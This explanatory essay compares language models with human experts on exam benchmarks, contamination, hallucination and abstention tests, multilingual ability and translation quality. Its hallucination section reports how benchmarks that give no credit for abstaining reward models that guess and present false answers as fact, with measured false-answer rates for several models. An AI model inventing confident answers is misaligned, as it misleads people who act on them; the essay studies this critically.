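Scores by subject are also inconclusive. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) analysed 29 models' answers to HLE's text-only multiple-choice questions. They found that one general factor dominated, so models that were strong in one field tended to be strong in the others. After controlling for this factor, results on two questions from the same field were hardly more alike than results on two questions from different fields. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns they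 found.

This would be like a group of students who differed in how well they did on exams overall, but not in which subjects they were best at. That fits the claim that models improve across many fields at once. Sharma and colleagues call the common factor general reasoning, but the same correlations could arise if larger models remembered more about every subject.

### Models and specialists in one field

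Unlike both exams above, *Quantum-Audit* (Afane, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares models with specialists who actually answered questions, in this case on quantum computing. The 43 researchers and practitioners, who each answered 30 questions, averaged 57.2%, and the experts among them averaged 74.6%. The best of the 26 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 84% on 2,000 multiple-choice questions.

The nine-point lead is uncertain, partly because the people answered 30 selected questions while the models answered all 2,000. Language models had also drafted half of the 2,000 questions from research papers, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 89.6% of those right, compared with 78.4% of the questions written by human experts. The human average is uncertain too, because the paper's appendix gives 79.4% for participants with at least five years' experience. On the questions written by people, the model leads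 by 4 points or trails by 1, depending on which expert average is used.

On a set of only 30 questions, someone who knows the field well enough to average 80% will often score 7 points higher or lower by chance. The highest participant score that Afane and colleagues list is 26 right, or 86.7%, and the model's 84% would correspond to about 25. The best models of early 2026 were probably about level with experienced specialists on multiple-choice questions in this field, and well ahead of the average participant.

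The models' knowledge also varied within the field. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 93% on basic concepts but 73% on security, where many questions concern recently published methods of attack. No model scored much above 74% on security, which is consistent with models' weaker recall of topics with few publications. The models also struggled with questions that contained a false assumption, such as that an algorithm can solve a much wider class of problems than it actually can. The best model rejected the false assumption in 65.7% of these questions. Afane and colleagues report no human score for these questions, so the results don't show whether specialists would have been harder to mislead.

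### Contamination

MMLU's questions came from the web, and the answers have been there for years. A model may have read them in training, so its score may partly measure memorisation. HLE's main question set is also public, but the organisers keep a private set to check for this.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in three ways. They first searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They flagged a question if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions, or about 71. These included six of the nine philosophy questions, though nine questions are too few to say much about a subject.

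A question on the web may not have been in a model's training text, and a model that saw it may not have memorised it. The paper's estimate that contamination added 4 points to MMLU scores comes from multiplying the models' accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by 0.4, not from comparing their accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions.

In their second experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar measured accuracy directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other MMLU questions from six subjects in two ways, once in different words and once with descriptions in place of names. Six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the versions with descriptions, a fall of 7 points. The scores of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B each fell by 14.6 points, while GPT-4o's didn't fall.

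The 7-point figure is uncertain for several reasons. The paper's breakdown by subject, which should cover the same answers, gives an average fall of 11.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, close to guessing. That is implausible for a reasoning model, and may mean that the testing program failed to read its answers properly. Reddy M and Karmakar instead suggest that the model had memorised the exam in a compressed form. Describing something without naming it also makes a question harder, because the reader must first work out what is being described. People might have lost marks too, but none were tested. On the other hand, a model that has memorised an answer may still recognise the reworded question, so the fall could also understate the effect of memorisation.

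In the third experiment, the models had to fill in a missing word from a question or a missing wrong answer from its list of options. By this method, 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation. However, comparing the results with random guessing sets too low a bar for memorisation, because someone who knows the subject can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and can think of a plausible wrong answer that shares half its words with the original.

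How much contamination matters depends on the human baseline. The next table lowers the score of a model that gets 90% on MMLU by each of the amounts above, then compares the result with the expert in three subjects (37%), the more generously imagined person (65%) and the estimated pooled experts (90%). The last row assumes that the model answered all of the 72.5% from memory and would otherwise have had to guess.

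| Adjustment for contamination | Model's score | Lead over expert in three subjects | Lead over generous estimate | Lead over pooled experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 53 | 25 | 0 |
| Average fall, 7 points | 83 | 46 | 18 | −7 |
| Average fall by subject, 11.5 points | 78.5 | 41 | 13 | −11 |
| Largest fall for any model, 14.6 points | 75.4 | 38 | 10 | −14 |
| Largest fall in any subject, 19.8 points | 70.2 | 33 | 5 | −20 |
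| Guesses on 72.5% of questions | 43 | 5 | −22 | −47 |

Any one of these adjustments would put the model below the pooled experts, so the claim that models beat experts on MMLU isn't safe. The model's lead over a single person is much more secure. The average fall of 7 points would cut its lead over the expert in three subjects from 53 points to 46, and its lead over the generous estimate from 25 to 18. The falls were measured on older models with lower scores, so a model at 90% might lose more or less. But it would have to lose more than any model in the experiment did to drop to the generous estimate.

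## False answers and admitted ignorance

MMLU has no "I don't know" option, and Humanity's Last Exam scores that reply zero, the same as a false answer. Anyone who acts on the answers needs to tell the two apart, because an invented drug dose can do harm, while an admission of ignorance only sends the person to look elsewhere. The value of a model's factual breadth therefore depends partly on how often it hallucinates (presents a false answer as fact) and how often it abstains.

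### Knowing a fact and knowing that one knows it

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The model did not know the date, but it answered each time instead of saying so. People can also misjudge what they know, as when one student is certain of a wrong date and another gives the right one but thinks it was a guess.

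One way to measure the second ability is to compare a model's probabilities with how often it is right. The model is calibrated if the two match, so that 70% of the answers it rates as 70% likely are correct. Calibration doesn't require knowledge. A model with no information about Kalai would be well calibrated if it gave every day of the year the same probability of being his birthday.

OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 suggest that a model can lose some of its ability to judge how likely its answers are to be correct. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were correct. After reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred answers, they matched less closely.

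### Why true training text still leads to false answers

Even a training text without a single error would produce a model that makes some false statements, according to a proof by Kalai and colleagues. It starts from an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them random errors, such as wrong birthdays. A model can sort the pile if the tester counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly is giving some false statements as much probability as true ones, so it will sometimes produce them. The result is:

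rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

For birthdays, the term in brackets is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration that ordinary pretraining pushes towards zero. A model that misclassifies 10% of such statements will therefore produce false ones at least about 20% of the time.

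Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. For facts of this kind, Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already proved a simpler bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of a sample that appears only once to estimate how much a sampler has yet to see. Many birthdays that appear once imply many others that don't appear at all, and on those a calibrated model spreads its probability over dates that are nearly all wrong. (Weak recall of rare facts that did appear adds further errors.)

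The proof covers models before post-training, and it doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would also predict ordinary text very poorly, and pretraining rewards accurate prediction.

### What tests reward

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but most tests penalise that. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. They conclude that hallucination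 persists because developers tune their models to do well on tests like these.

One proposed remedy is to state the penalty in the question. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would get one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and lose t/(1 − t) points for a false one. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A false answer loses one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. The American SAT once deducted points for wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have done so too.

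The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it only shows what a model would do if it were trained to maximise its score. The records of which models abstain give some evidence of whether benchmark scores shaped any particular model this way.

### SimpleQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 to test how well models recall obscure facts without search or answer options. It had 4,326 questions, 119 of which asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removed near-duplicates, corrected answers and kept 1,000 questions, favouring those that leading models got wrong. One question asks which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

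The next table shows results from 2025, in percent. A model's share of false answers is the share of questions it attempted minus the share it got right.

| Model | Right | False | Not attempted | Right minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 | −19.7 |

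GPT-4.1 gave twice as many right answers as Claude Opus 4 and ranked above it on the benchmark's main score, which averages accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. It also gave more than three times as many false answers. If the score were instead the number of right answers minus the number of false ones, Claude Opus 4 would rank higher.

These models are more than a year old, but later ones differ just as much in how often they decline to answer. In Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* results without extra instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. The models it retested went from declining 15% of questions on average to declining under 1%.

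So a model with a low attempt rate may still know many of the answers, and a single instruction can change that rate. The gap between Claude and Gemini also complicates the incentive account. Both developers faced the same leaderboards, yet Anthropic released models that declined most of the questions, so the tests don't force developers to train models that guess. The tests still made the cautious models look worse, as the account predicts. Epoch's current scores count only right answers, so they measure parametric knowledge but not hallucination.

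### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience penalises false answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched it in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy for current models (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). In one question, the model has to name the Arkansas county that contained a 79-acre farm in a 1963 court case.

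The model gets no documents or tools, and its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A second model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right figure is 24.8, for example, "25" is partly correct. Three measures follow:

accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

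hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't give the right one. It leaves out the questions the model gets right, so a rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of the model's answers are false.

The net score subtracts as much for a false answer as it adds for a right one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. Jackson and colleagues didn't state this threshold in their prompt, though Kalai and colleagues would want it included.

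### Results on AA-Omniscience

Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

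If Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and its net score was 46, then it answered 22% falsely and either abstained or was partly correct on the other 10%. It gave a false answer to 22 of every 32 questions it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of about 69%. On the original question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a slightly higher rate for the same model, 72.6%, with an accuracy of 67.2%. Those two figures imply a net score of 43, which matches the score the company published at the time.

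The same calculation works in reverse for Gemini 4 Carbon, whose hallucination rate was 11%.

| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| False | 22 | 5 |
| Declined or partly right | 10 | 37 |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but about a quarter of its definite answers are false, compared with about one in 14 of Carbon's. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a false answer loses half as many points as a right one gains, a penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest for a future version, the two models score almost the same. If it loses nine times as many, the penalty for a 90% confidence threshold, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130, unless stating the penalty made Fable 5.1 more cautious.

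A low hallucination rate on its own is weak evidence of knowledge. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original test, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is more impressive, but since Argon wasn't among the top three on net score, it can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 declined or only partly answered ten. If it learned the answer to one of those, it would still give 22 false answers, but out of 31 questions it didn't get right instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%. This effect explains part of the difference between Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Fable 5, whose rate on the original test was 63.6%. The rest comes from extra guessing. Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more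 right answers per hundred questions than Fable 5 and about 1.8 more false ones, so its net score didn't change.

When the test launched, the best net score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the original test. Most of Anthropic's gain came from wider knowledge. Claude 4.1 Opus gave about 36 right and 31 false answers per hundred questions. Fable 5.1 gave 67 and 24, but it was less likely to admit ignorance when it didn't have the answer. Google's two Gemini 4 models now combine wide knowledge with frequent abstention, though this loses them some right answers.

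Jackson and colleagues also found that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less, which is further evidence that the two abilities are separate. They acknowledge that the questions may favour OpenAI's models because GPT-5 wrote them, and that the questions are all in English, with many drawn from British and American sources. The share of false answers is also likely to be higher than in everyday use, because the questions had to be hard for current models.

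### Human error as a comparison

Some defenders of the models point out that people misremember too, and conclude that hallucination is no special failing. Kalai and colleagues partly agree, comparing models to students who bluff. But they add that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, because inventing someone's birthday there soon leads to embarrassment.

Neither Haas and colleagues nor Jackson and colleagues gave their questions to people, so there is no human hallucination rate on either test to compare with Fable 5.1's 69% or Carbon's 11%. The formulas still limit what a person could score. Someone with perfect judgement about their own memory would answer only the questions they knew, and their net score would equal their accuracy. To match Gemini 4 Carbon, they would have to know 54% of the answers across all the topics, which range from taxation to Python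 programming and are meant to be hard for non-experts. It is very unlikely that anyone does, so the best models still lead a single person when false answers are penalised. This would not have been true in November 2025, when a person who answered "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would have scored zero, which was higher than the scores of all but three of the models.

The same person would easily do better on the hallucination rate, because someone who knew 5 answers in 100 and declined the rest would have a rate of zero. To reach 69%, they would have to make up answers to about 66 of the other 95 questions, after being told that it was better to admit ignorance. People do misremember, but few would name a county for an Arkansas farm they had never heard of.

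The reply is stronger when the models are compared with specialists. A lawyer knows at once that she has never studied virology, but she half-remembers thousands of cases and may confidently attach the wrong county to one of them. A fair test would compare the models with a pool of experts who are given the same instruction and the same penalty.

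## Languages: models compared with human polyglots

No person understands 200 languages, as Bengio says, but how far models outdo people depends on what counts as understanding one.

### What it means to know a language

European language schools grade learners on the Common European Framework of Reference, which the Council of Europe published in 2001. The framework has six levels, from A1 to C2. A learner at A1 can introduce herself and ask simple questions. At B2 she can talk with native speakers without strain on either side, and at C2 she understands practically everything she hears or reads. Examiners can grade reading, writing, listening and speaking separately, because many people read a language far better than they speak it.

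Polyglots mostly became famous for speaking, while nearly all multilingual tests of models use written text. The evidence about people and models therefore comes largely from different halves of the Framework. Many chatbots also have a voice mode, but scores on written tests are weak evidence of how well it works.

### The most accomplished polyglots

Giuseppe Mezzofanti, a cardinal from Bologna who died in 1849, reputedly spoke between 38 and 50 languages. Admirers of Emil Krebs, a German diplomat who died in 1930, put his total at nearly 70. George Campbell, a Scottish linguist at the BBC World Service, spoke 44 and had a working knowledge of about 20 more. These totals are based mainly on accounts by people who met the men or on what the men had read and written. Nobody tested any of them in all the languages he was said to know.

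Claims to speak dozens of languages can turn out to be false when tested. Ziad Fazah, who grew up in Lebanon, says he speaks 59 languages, and the *Guinness Book of World Records* listed him with 58 until its 1998 edition. On a Chilean television programme, native speakers asked him simple questions in several of those languages. He could not answer them, and Guinness later removed him.

Powell Janulus, a Canadian, has the best-tested total of any polyglot. He entered the Guinness records in 1985 with 42 languages, and had to hold a two-hour conversation with a native speaker of each. This suggests something like B2 in speaking and listening, but doesn't show how well he could write in those languages.

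The number of languages a polyglot knows depends heavily on the standard of proficiency. By her own account, the Hungarian interpreter Kató Lomb could interpret in nine or ten languages, but in only four without preparation, and she could follow journalism in another 11. Her total is therefore four, ten or about twenty. Ioannis Ikonomou had learned 15 languages by the age of 20 and has translated for the European Commission since 2002, which is evidence of professional ability in at least some of his languages.

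Researchers have studied such people mainly to learn about the brain. Katrin Amunts and colleagues compared Krebs's preserved brain with 11 others and found an unusual cell structure in Broca's area, a region involved in speech. Saima Malik-Moraleda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues scanned 34 polyglots, 16 of whom knew ten or more languages. Their language areas generally responded more strongly to languages they knew better. Neither project verified how many languages its subjects knew, and the polyglots in the scanning study rated their own proficiency.

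Study time alone would stop anyone from learning 200 languages. The US Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, allows at least 600 hours of classes for the languages easiest for English speakers, such as Spanish, and about 2,200 for the hardest, such as Japanese. At 600 hours each, 200 languages would take 41 years of studying eight hours a day, every day. Janulus's 42 would take just under nine years at the same rate. Related languages take less time, but a learner also has to keep up the earlier ones.

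### Writing in the right language

The lowest threshold for a model is producing text in a language when asked. In 2024, Google used its language model PaLM 2 to help add 110 languages to Google Translate, bringing the total to 243. Meta had earlier built NLLB-200, a model that translates between some 200 languages, and FLORES-200, a set of about 3,000 sentences in those languages for testing translation.

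Such totals include languages that a system handles badly. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual contest between translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores people gave the entries, on a scale from 0 to 100. The NLLB system scored 24.1 for Icelandic, compared with 87.5 for a professional translation of the same texts.

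Some systems translated into the wrong language. When asked for Maasai, which is spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, they often produced Swahili. For Egyptian Arabic, they tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Six systems also failed an automatic check for Marathi, an Indian language, and many of their translations were partly or mainly in Hindi. A few systems used the wrong alphabet despite instructions. Serbian can be written in Cyrillic or Latin letters, and Llama 3.1 8B used Latin almost entirely when the task required Cyrillic.

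Even if half of Google Translate's 243 languages failed a basic check of this kind, the remaining 120 or so would still outnumber Krebs's. Google Translate is a service rather than a single model, but by this standard it covers far more languages than any known polyglot. However, a language normally counts towards a polyglot's total only if the person can do more than produce some text in it.

### Answering questions in many languages

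A higher threshold for knowing a language is answering test questions in it nearly as well as in English. Belebele, another test from Meta, has the same 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages in 122 languages and variants. The answers are in the passages, so Belebele tests reading rather than parametric knowledge. Global-MMLU, which has the MMLU exam questions in 42 languages, tests both. Global-MMLU reports that 28% of the questions examined required knowledge tied to a particular culture, usually a Western one, so a model that reads Bengali well can still lose marks for not knowing American law.

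MMLU-ProX, which uses identical versions of a harder exam in 29 languages, reports score differences of up to 24 percentage points between languages with plenty of text and those with little. The gap is smaller for stronger models. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on professionally translated MMLU questions in 14 languages, the model scored about 90% in most of them, including Bengali and Indonesian, but only about 80% in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers.

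If "nearly as well" means within five points, GPT-5 had passed in about a dozen of those languages. That is far fewer than the 42 in which Janulus could hold a conversation, but OpenAI tested only 14. No polyglot appears to have taken such an exam, and most would fail it even in their first language, because it also tests specialist subjects such as virology. A fairer comparison would use only reading questions, such as Belebele's, with polyglots answering them in every language they claim to know.

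Multiple-choice questions also don't require a model to write. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader test in 30 languages that includes open-ended writing and summaries of texts in another language. These tasks are closer to the writing half of the Framework.

### Why languages with less text do worse

A model learns a language's words and grammar from text in that language, so it has less to learn from when a language has little text online. English made up about 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text. A model can reuse much of what it learned from one language when it reads a related one, such as Hindi and Marathi. As the WMT entries showed, it can also switch from one to the other by mistake.

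Models can differ widely in languages with little text, such as Icelandic, which has fewer than half a million speakers. WMT25's judges gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 77.6 for Icelandic and Anthropic's Claude 4 only 47.8. The two models were less than two points apart in translation from Czech into German, for which there is much more text. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with only 7 billion parameters, scored 63.2 in Icelandic, ahead of Claude 4 and several far larger models. Its developers had trained it specifically for translation, which suggests that suitable training matters more than size for such languages.

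### Facts that stay in one language

A person who learns a fact from a Hebrew newspaper can report it in any other language she speaks well. A model may be unable to do this, because a question in Polish may not trigger what it learned from the Hebrew text.

Omer Goldman and colleagues at Google built ECLeKTic to measure how often models transfer knowledge between languages. They found topics that had a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, wrote questions about them in that language, and translated the questions into the other 11. If a model answers correctly in the original language but fails on the translation, it has the fact and can't recall it in the second language. The leading models of early 2025 often failed in this way. The test assumes that a fact missing from the Polish Wikipedia is rare in Polish text. This won't always be true, but exceptions would make transfer look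 better than it is.

Mosolova and Seddah looked for the same problem in everyday knowledge in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, published in July 2026. They used quizzes from OpenQuizzDB, a site that collects them for human players. The multilingual part of their dataset has 3,300 multiple-choice questions, each in English, French, Italian, Spanish, German and Dutch. They tested 30 models that anyone can download, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. On average, the models got 51% right in English and French and 45% in Dutch. Guessing would give 25% in any of the languages.

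The average model answered 52% of the questions correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Mosolova and Seddah take this as a sign that models can't always reach their knowledge from every language. Guessing could produce the same figure, however. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts in all six languages and guesses separately in each language on the rest. Its expected accuracy is k + 0.25 × (1 − k), so an average of 47.7%, which is what the models got across the six languages, implies that k is about 30%. On a question that it guesses, the chance of getting some versions right and others wrong is:

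1 − 0.75⁶ − 0.25⁶ = 0.82

Multiplying this by the 70% of questions that the model guesses gives 57%, slightly more than the 52% that Mosolova and Seddah observed. Real models probably don't guess independently in each language, because a wrong option that looks plausible in Italian will often look plausible in Spanish too. The 52% may therefore still include some real failures of transfer, but ECLeKTic is better evidence for them.

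Differences in average scores are harder to explain by guessing. LLaMmlein 7B, trained only on German, scored 46% in German and 36% in Italian and Spanish. The five best models all scored 2 to 4 points higher in French than in English, possibly because French speakers wrote many of the quizzes.

### French cheese and John McEnroe

The larger, French-only part of the quiz collection has 8,640 questions on 288 topics, and it reveals a gap in the models' knowledge that academic exams don't. The models averaged 69% on history but 46% on music and 47% on food. All 30 models knew the diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four knew what is on Katniss's pin in *The Hunger Games*. Encyclopedias and textbooks probably repeat historical facts more often than the details of films and songs.

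Mosolova and Seddah also asked five French-speaking colleagues to answer the same questions on the six topics where the models did best and the six where they did worst. The models did better than the people on the easy topics, which included cities of the world, Microsoft and Alan Turing. The people did better on the hard ones, such as French cheeses, the comedian Jean-Marie Bigard and the tennis player John McEnroe.

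Each topic has beginner, intermediate and expert questions. People's scores fell steadily from one level to the next, but on the hard topics the models scored close to chance even on beginner questions. One beginner question is which factory-made cheese comes in red wax, and a French shopper who knows little about cheese would probably say Babybel.

The comparison favours people on the hard topics, because Mosolova and Seddah chose those topics because the models scored low on them. The model average also includes models trained on little or no French, and the comparison included no commercial frontier models. The human participants were five colleagues with an average age of 30, who aren't a representative sample. Mosolova and Seddah call the comparison a pilot.

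It still shows that a model can lack knowledge that an ordinary person has. Such gaps may be easy to fill. A web search tool raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, from 47% to 79% on the French questions.

### Learning a new language from one book

The tests so far measure what models retained from training, but polyglots are also admired for learning new languages quickly. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues compared a person with several models at learning Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. The linguist Eline Visser, a member of the team, had written a grammar of Kalamang several hundred pages long.

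The models received passages from the grammar, a word list and some translated sentences in their prompts, then translated new sentences. Tanzer, who had never studied Kalamang, learned it from the same materials and took the same test. The team scored each translation from 0 to 100 using chrF, which measures how many short sequences of letters the translation shares with a reference translation.

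| Direction | Best model | Tanzer |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

Tanzer's lead was larger in the harder direction, translating into Kalamang. The models of 2023 couldn't take in the whole grammar book at once. A few months later, Google gave the full book to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had a much longer context window, and reported that it translated into Kalamang about as well as Tanzer had.

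Seth Aycock and colleagues later tested which parts of the grammar book had helped, by separating its explanations from its example sentences with English translations. They found that almost all the improvement came from the examples, which suggests that the model was not studying the grammar as a student would. A small, conventional translation model trained on those examples did about as well as a large language model given the whole book. They got similar results for Nepali and Guarani, which the models had already seen in training.

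Grammatical information did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was well formed. When translating, though, the models seem to have matched new sentences to examples rather than applied the book's rules. That doesn't make the translations worse, and people learn from examples too. But the experiment is weaker evidence of competence than it first appeared, because a model that relies on examples will struggle with constructions the examples don't cover.

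### Models and professional translators

The highest threshold is translating as well as a professional. WMT's organisers test this by commissioning translations from agencies and mixing them with the machines' output. In 2025, they chose recent texts from news, social media, fiction and speech, which were less likely to be in the models' training data. They also used software to pick harder passages. For most language pairs, judges marked each error as minor or major, then gave the passage a score out of 100.

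| Direction | Professional | Best machine | Machine's lead | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 12.9 | Paid crowd workers |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 7.9 | University annotators |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 6.3 | Translators or linguists |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 5.5 | Paid crowd workers |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 4.2 | University annotators |
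| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 3.0 | Paid crowd workers |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 2.8 | University annotators |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2.3 | Paid crowd workers |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 0.2 | Paid crowd workers |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 | Paid crowd workers |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 | Translators or linguists |
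| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 | Translators |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 | Translators |

For two more pairs, professional translators marked the errors and a formula converted them into penalty points. The human translation came first from Japanese into Chinese, and it tied with two machines from English into Korean. Overall, professionals came first or tied for first in six of 15 pairs. The best machine overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led or tied the other machines in 14 of the contest's 16 pairs. (English to Italian had no human translation.)

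The outcome may depend on who judged the translations. Human translations came top in five of the six language pairs judged by translators or linguists, and in one of the nine judged by other people. Translators and linguists may notice errors that others miss, or may prefer the style of their own profession. The split could also be a coincidence, because several agencies supplied the human translations and some did better work than others. Two of the machines' wins, from Czech into German and from English into Czech, each rest on a single annotator's judgement.

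In the Serbian part of the contest, a researcher with experience in human translation marked 40 documents again, noting both errors and passages that sounded especially natural. Gemini again made fewer errors than the professional, but slightly more of the professional's wording sounded especially natural, about 4.2% of the words against Gemini's 3.5%. Of the fifteen translated passages with no errors, seven were Gemini's and three were the professional's.

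The Maasai scores are too low to support any conclusion. Professional translators should score far above 9.6 out of 100 in a language they work in, so either the translation or the scoring went badly wrong. When several judges scored the same Maasai passages, their scores hardly agreed.

In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) argue that human translations are no longer the best available. They examined earlier WMT contests in which experts had marked every error. The human reference translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Depending on the pair, 19 to 87% of its passages had at least one error. But the 2025 results count against a steady decline in the ranking of human translations. From Japanese into Chinese, they rose from second place in 2024 to first in 2025, even though the machines had a year to improve.

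Wider results also show machine translation improving relative to human translation without clearly surpassing it. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) placed human translations in the top group for seven of 11 language pairs. In the following year's contest, they were in the top group for six of 15. The languages and texts changed between the two contests, so the fall is only a rough guide to machine progress. The human translations also do not represent the best that people can do. Kocmi and colleagues note that professional agencies made them without the extra rounds of editing that a published novel or a sworn legal translation would get.

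By 2026, the organisers had largely stopped treating a translation written from scratch as the standard. According to WMT (2026), the reference translations for its task on measuring quality are machine output that people have edited, that software has selected and reviewed, or both. But software can misjudge quality badly. In 2025, the automatic rankings put Shy-hunyuan-MT first for Egyptian Arabic, while the human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100.

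Leaving Maasai aside, Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well as professionals at translating into eight of the 12 languages with a human comparison: Chinese (from English only), Ukrainian, Russian, Bhojpuri, German, Czech, Serbian and Korean. Most professional translators work mainly into their native language, so a person who did the same in all eight would be extraordinary. But Lomb worked professionally with 16 languages, and nobody scored her translations against those of other professionals. Newer models may well match professionals in many more than eight languages, but it is still unproven that a model translates at a professional level in more languages than any polyglot.

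## How fast models read and write

A model's speed is easier to measure than its command of a language, because measuring speed takes only a clock and a count of tokens. Once a frontier model starts its answer, it writes several thousand words a minute, far faster than anyone types or speaks. But it may work for several minutes first. Counting that time, a strong model can take longer to produce a short answer than an average typist would take to copy it.

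### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

A model processes a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of them at once. The chips store intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that they don't have to process the prompt again for every word of the answer.

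In the second phase, decoding, the model writes its output. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips have to finish one before starting the next. Reading a 2,000-word report may take only a few passes through the network, while writing one takes about 2,700.

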